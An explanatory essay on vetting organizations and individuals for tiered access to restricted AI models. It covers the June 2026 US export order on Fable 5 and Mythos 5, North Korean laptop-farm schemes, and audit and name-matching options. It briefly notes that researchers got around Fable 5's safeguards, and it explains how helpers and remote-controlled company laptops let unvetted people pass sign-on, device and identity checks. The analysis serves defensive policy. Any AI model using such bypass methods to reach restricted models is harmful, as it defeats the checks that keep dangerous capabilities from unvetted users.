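Checking individuals can't reveal some of the biggest risks. A government could order a company to share its access even if every engineer there had a clean record. Anthropic considers whether someone could compel an organization to hand over its access, and who the organization's work is ultimately for. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

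Relying on employers to check users is also fast. Once Anthropic has approved Tarnbrook, Pavel can add a new analyst in minutes. If attackers break into Tarnbrook on a Friday night, the team can't wait weeks for an AI developer to check the specialist it just brought in. As of early December 2026, Anthropic reports that applications for Red Team Access, one of the higher tiers, are already taking longer than its two-week target because of high demand.

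Collecting every worker's documents would also create a privacy risk, because thieves would want a developer's list of people who know how to attack banks and power grids, along with copies of their passports. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside supplier may have exposed about 70,000 users' government ID photos. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* adds that identity checks on individual users improve security but may make AI services harder to use.

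These are strong arguments, but they assume that the employer knows what its users are doing and wants to stop misuse. Pavel knows Ruth, but an administrator at a bank with 40,000 employees may never have met the people on the access list, some of whom the bank hired over video. And if Ruth's manager told her to lend Joel her login, the company's power to discipline her does not help.

The gap predates the current programs. When OpenAI introduced identity checks for organizations in April 2025, Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, pointed out that the checks didn't verify individual users, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*. Litan also thought verifying users wouldn't be enough, because criminals can take over a computer that is already logged in.

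### What changes after approval

An organization's application describes its team when it applies, but teams change. If a company has 75 approved testers and replaces a fifth of them each year, 15 newcomers a year get access without review by the developer. After three years, about half the original team remains (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

Some of the evidence used to vet an organization is about individuals. For example, if a small testing firm's two certified testers leave, the firm no longer has the skills that got it Red Team Access. Anthropic's help page doesn't mention renewing the evidence when a team changes. OpenAI's addendum requires customers to report material changes, but leaves them to decide what is material.

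The developer also has little information about contractors and subsidiaries. If Pavel adds someone with a Tarnbrook e-mail address, that person could be an employee, an analyst from an outside firm or one of Pellow's engineers. Pavel presumably knows which, but he may not know whether the outside firm has passed the work on to someone else.

### Controls the organization declares

For the upper tiers, Anthropic asks each organization to attest to a list of security controls, including background checks. The table, based on the requirements in early December 2026, shows which of these controls Anthropic could check itself.

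| Declared control | Tiers | Could Anthropic check it? |
|---|---|---|
| API keys replaced at least every seven days | All | Yes, for keys to its own service |
| Accounts on the company's e-mail domain | Red Team, Specialized | Yes, from users' addresses |
| Single sign-on | Specialized | Yes, from how users log in |
| Multi-factor authentication, phishing-resistant in the upper tiers | All | Partly; the employer's sign-on system can report the method, but Anthropic has to trust the report |
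| Organization-controlled devices | Red Team, Specialized | Partly, for example by requiring a certificate that the company installs on its laptops |
| Managed devices with malware protection | Specialized | Partly, with reports from the company's device software |
| Outbound network controls | Red Team, Specialized | Only with a test or audit inside the company |
| Background checks | Red Team, Specialized | Only by examining the employer's or screening firm's records |

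Claude Console already checks API key settings and seat counts automatically, but these checks don't vet the people who use the accounts and keys. Background checks do, but they are among the hardest controls to verify from outside the organization.

Outside audits can provide limited evidence that a company screens its staff. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access can submit a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, an international information security standard whose controls include staff screening. An auditor may have looked at a sample of the company's screening records. But the certificate may cover only part of the company, and Anthropic also accepts other evidence of a security program, such as a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year.

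A company that makes a false declaration could lose its access, and a written lie would look bad in court after an attack. Honest mistakes are probably more common than lies. Pavel might declare that Tarnbrook does background checks because its HR department screens employees, without realizing that nobody has screened the contractors.

A background check can fail even when the company actually carries it out. Many commercial checks search court and employment records under the name the worker gave. If the worker has stolen someone's identity, the search returns that person's clean record.

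### The June 2026 export order

In June 2026, the US government needed information about individual users that Anthropic's approvals didn't record. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed that this justified a recall, but complied.

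*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic couldn't sort Fable 5's huge public audience by nationality in an evening, which is unsurprising. Mythos 5 is a better test because it had few customers, all selected by Anthropic. Anthropic still couldn't separate the model's foreign users from the Americans quickly enough. With a week's notice, it could perhaps have asked each partner for a list.

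An ordinary identity check on every user might not have solved the problem either. Anthropic accepts a driver's license as identification, and a US license usually doesn't prove citizenship. US export rules also generally treat permanent residents like citizens, so a French passport wouldn't show whether its holder could use the model. A developer has to decide which facts it needs before it collects documents.

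Employers would also have had to check who had access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find out whether foreign employees, contractors or affiliates could use the models directly or indirectly, for example through automated tools. Tarnbrook's HR department would know Ruth's nationality but might not know who can send questions to the agent in the security team's chat channel.

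In a second letter to Anthropic on June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed the license requirement for giving Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organizations "and their foreign national employees" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. The government had named the organizations and left them to decide which of their employees should use the model. The quoted exemption covers employees but doesn't mention contractors, so a self-employed foreign analyst like Joel might still have needed a license until June 30, when the government lifted the controls on both models.

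The government returned to organization-level vetting within two weeks, even for the less restricted model, and supporters of such vetting can fairly cite this. But the order began with a dispute over Fable 5's safeguards, and the second letter was a temporary compromise. Neither letter shows that officials had studied how well the trusted organizations screened their staff.

The order's legal basis was also disputed. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department often sends companies private letters requiring export licenses, but not for such a broad group. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had long held that using software remotely isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill in Congress would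 give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not already have that power. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### North Korean workers under false names

For years, North Korea has placed IT workers in remote jobs at Western companies under false identities to earn money for its government. These cases are a good test of employer screening because the employers interviewed the workers, sent them laptops and paid them, often without knowing who the workers really were.

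On October 13, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people in a scheme that affected more than 70 US companies. Agents had seized about 187 devices and searched more than 40 suspected "laptop farms" in Texas. According to *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026), the defendants allegedly held remote jobs from 2019 through 2025 and collected about $3 million in pay. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) reports that the victims included cybersecurity organizations.

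An earlier scheme used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get remote IT jobs at more than 100 companies, and earned more than $5 million. In April 2026, the Justice Department announced prison terms of 108 and 92 months for two men who had run it from New Jersey (*Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*). Holland & Knight (2026) cites an estimate that such schemes bring North Korea $800 million a year.

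A laptop farm makes a worker abroad appear to be in the United States. The employer ships a company laptop to an American address, where a paid helper keeps it switched on and connected to the internet. The helper installs remote-control software or attaches a small device that relays the screen and keyboard. The worker then uses the company's own laptop remotely, and the employer sees an American home connection.

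An unvetted person who uses a company account and device with a helper's assistance would get around most of the controls that Anthropic asks organizations to declare. The account is on the company's domain, the company manages the device, and the login goes through single sign-on. If the login needs a touch on a security key, the helper can provide it.

Besides looking after laptops, helpers now appear on camera in interviews, verify false identities, take drug tests and submit fingerprints, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). An AI developer's identity check could fail in the same way if a helper held up a real passport and took the selfie, and the worker then used the account.

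Some workers also hire freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do the job for a fraction of the salary. The AI developer would then have approved a company that hired a false employee, who hired the person using the model.

US arms-export rules generally required a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment to keep some of its technical data from foreigners who lacked permission. One of the conspirators abroad still had access to the company's laptop and files for about ten weeks in early 2024, and stole some of this data. The case is especially relevant to restricted models because, in the June 26 letter, the Commerce Department trusted approved organizations to make similar judgements about their staff.

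A false employee could leak a restricted model's answers without asking it for anything unusual. The FBI reports that most of these workers must record their screens so their managers can track their work. They make the recordings on their own devices. If the job involved using a restricted model to find flaws in the employer's software, the recording would show the flaws and the model's answers.

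The risk to any one approved organization is hard to estimate. Prosecutors announce the cases in which screening failed, so the figures don't show how many job applicants employers turned away. A company with a small security team that meets in person is in much less danger than one that hires programmers it never sees. The published accounts of these schemes describe stolen data and source code, not misuse of restricted models. Still, a well-known employer's name on an application for model access is weak evidence about its remote staff. Even a US federal agency hired one of these workers, according to *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (Alger, 2026).

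The FBI suggests that employers improve their screening with live verification, several forms of identification and closer cooperation between HR and security staff. It also warns that strict filters have an unusually high risk of harming honest employees and excluding qualified applicants. A developer that required such filters from every customer would expose all of its customers' employees and applicants to that risk.

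### Two systems that check organizations and individuals

The US government already checks both the organization and the individual in some fields. To work with classified information, a company needs a facility clearance. A government agency or a company that already has clearance must sponsor the applicant, and officials examine its ownership, foreign ties and senior managers. The facility clearance doesn't give employees access to classified information, because each one also needs a personnel clearance and a reason to see the particular information.

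An employee applying for a personnel clearance fills in a long form about past homes, jobs, debts and foreign contacts. Investigators check records and, at the higher levels, interview people who know the applicant. In early 2025, new top-secret cases took about eight months on average, even excluding the slowest 10%. Each investigation costs more than $5,000. Some people can start earlier with an interim clearance, which the government grants after a shorter review and can withdraw.

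Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens face a lighter version of this vetting. A laboratory must register with the federal government, list its pathogens, rooms and staff, and accept inspections. Everyone with access needs approval, which follows an FBI check of their fingerprints and records. The law excludes several groups, including people with serious criminal convictions, fugitives, unlawful drug users and most citizens of countries that the US designates as sponsors of terrorism. Approval usually takes weeks rather than months, and people must renew it at least every three years. When a laboratory ends someone's access, it must tell the government immediately.

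For the most dangerous pathogens, such as Ebola and the anthrax bacterium, the government checks each person for a disqualifying record, and the laboratory must also assess the person's suitability and keep watching their behavior for problems. These checks cover different things, so an AI developer that checked users itself would still need their employers' help.

| | Classified work | Dangerous pathogens | Anthropic's Specialized Access |
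|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the organization | Ownership, managers and foreign ties | Registration and inspections | Detailed review with the US government |
| Check on each person | Government investigation | FBI check of fingerprints and records | Background check by the employer, which declares that it does them |
| Usual time per person | Months | Weeks | Depends on the employer |
| Where the work happens | Usually an approved site | A registered laboratory | Possibly anywhere, on a device the organization controls |

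An individual investigation can catch things an employer may miss, such as hidden debts, undisclosed foreign contacts or a stolen identity. An impostor might pass a video interview but would find it much harder to fake former neighbors for an investigator to question.

Vetting can't ensure that someone stays honest. Federal investigators found that a serving US soldier with "secret" clearance took money to host computers for the North Korean scheme at home in California, according to The Stack. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who died in 2008 before any trial, had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins had a clearance, and an expert panel later found that his history of mental illness would have disqualified him from holding one if the Army had known about it.

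Someone who works with anthrax has to go to the laboratory, where colleagues can see whether they are the person the FBI approved. Classified work also usually happens at a controlled site. People use restricted AI models over the internet, so the person who passed the check can later give someone else the login without anyone noticing. Vetting individuals therefore provides less assurance for AI models unless the login also ties each session to the person who passed, and a hardware key does this only partly.

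### Checking individuals only in the highest tiers

A developer could keep organization-level vetting for most users and check individuals only where the model has the fewest restrictions. Specialized Access has the lowest seat limit, so it would be the obvious place to start. If 200 organizations each filled all 25 seats, clearance-style investigations at $5,000 per person would cost $25 million.

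The delay is a bigger objection than the cost. An organization that lost a tester might wait eight months for a replacement. A records check like the one for access to pathogens would be quicker, and people who already have a clearance could skip it. Interim approval for a lower tier of access would let newcomers do some of their work while they waited. Anthropic already lets organizations get a lower tier while they are under review for a higher one.

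Critics can also fairly argue that the checks would be in the wrong place. An impostor would probably look for a job at a company with Defense Access, because every tier includes Mythos models and Defense Access has no default limit on users. But Defense Access is the lower tier and blocks more of the dangerous work, so if developers have to ration expensive checks, it makes sense to start with people who could attack a power grid.

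### Delegated checks with audits

Under a second approach, Tarnbrook would check each user's identity and background to a standard set by the developer, and keep the evidence. The developer would never hold Ruth's passport, and an outside auditor would test the declaration about background checks by examining a sample of the evidence.

An audit like this is good at finding careless employers. Suppose a company has 75 users and has skipped the check for five of them. An auditor who examines ten randomly chosen records has a 52% chance of finding at least one missing check, and one who examines 20 has an 80% chance. If the company skipped only one person, the chances fall to 13% and 27%. The auditor could examine all 75 records, which wouldn't be much work.

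An audit of personnel files is bad at finding impostors. A North Korean worker with a stolen identity would have a complete file, with a genuine-looking ID and a clean criminal record, and the auditor would confirm that the employer had followed the procedure. To detect impostors, the auditor would have to meet some users in person, or video-call them without notice, and compare them with the photographs on file.

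Those who do the checks also need supervision. In 2014, federal prosecutors accused USIS, a private company that did clearance investigations for the US government, of submitting at least 665,000 investigations as complete without the required quality review. USIS allegedly did this to increase its revenue. It settled in 2015 by giving up at least $30 million in payments. An auditor chosen and paid by the AI company's customers could have a similar incentive to work quickly and find few problems.

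### Small named teams

Anthropic could ask in-house teams in its upper tiers for a list of members, not just a headcount, and for notice whenever the list changes. This would take Pavel a few minutes a month.

A list of names doesn't prove that anyone on it is honest or real. But the developer could compare lists from different customers, which no single employer can do. The workers in the October case allegedly used the stolen identities of more than 25 people in false employment records. The scheme reached more than 70 companies, so some names may well have appeared at several. CrowdStrike, which assisted the investigation, found that workers had also reused one disguised device across several jobs, according to Otto. If the developer found the same name or device in seats at four companies, it would have reason to call each of them.

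Some matches would have innocent causes, since contractors often have several clients and many people share a name. A central list of people with dangerous skills also raises privacy concerns. Customers could hash the names and e-mail addresses, which would still allow comparisons but wouldn't completely hide people's identities. A careful impostor could defeat the comparison by using a new identity for every job, but would need new documents each time and perhaps another helper to hold them up to the camera.
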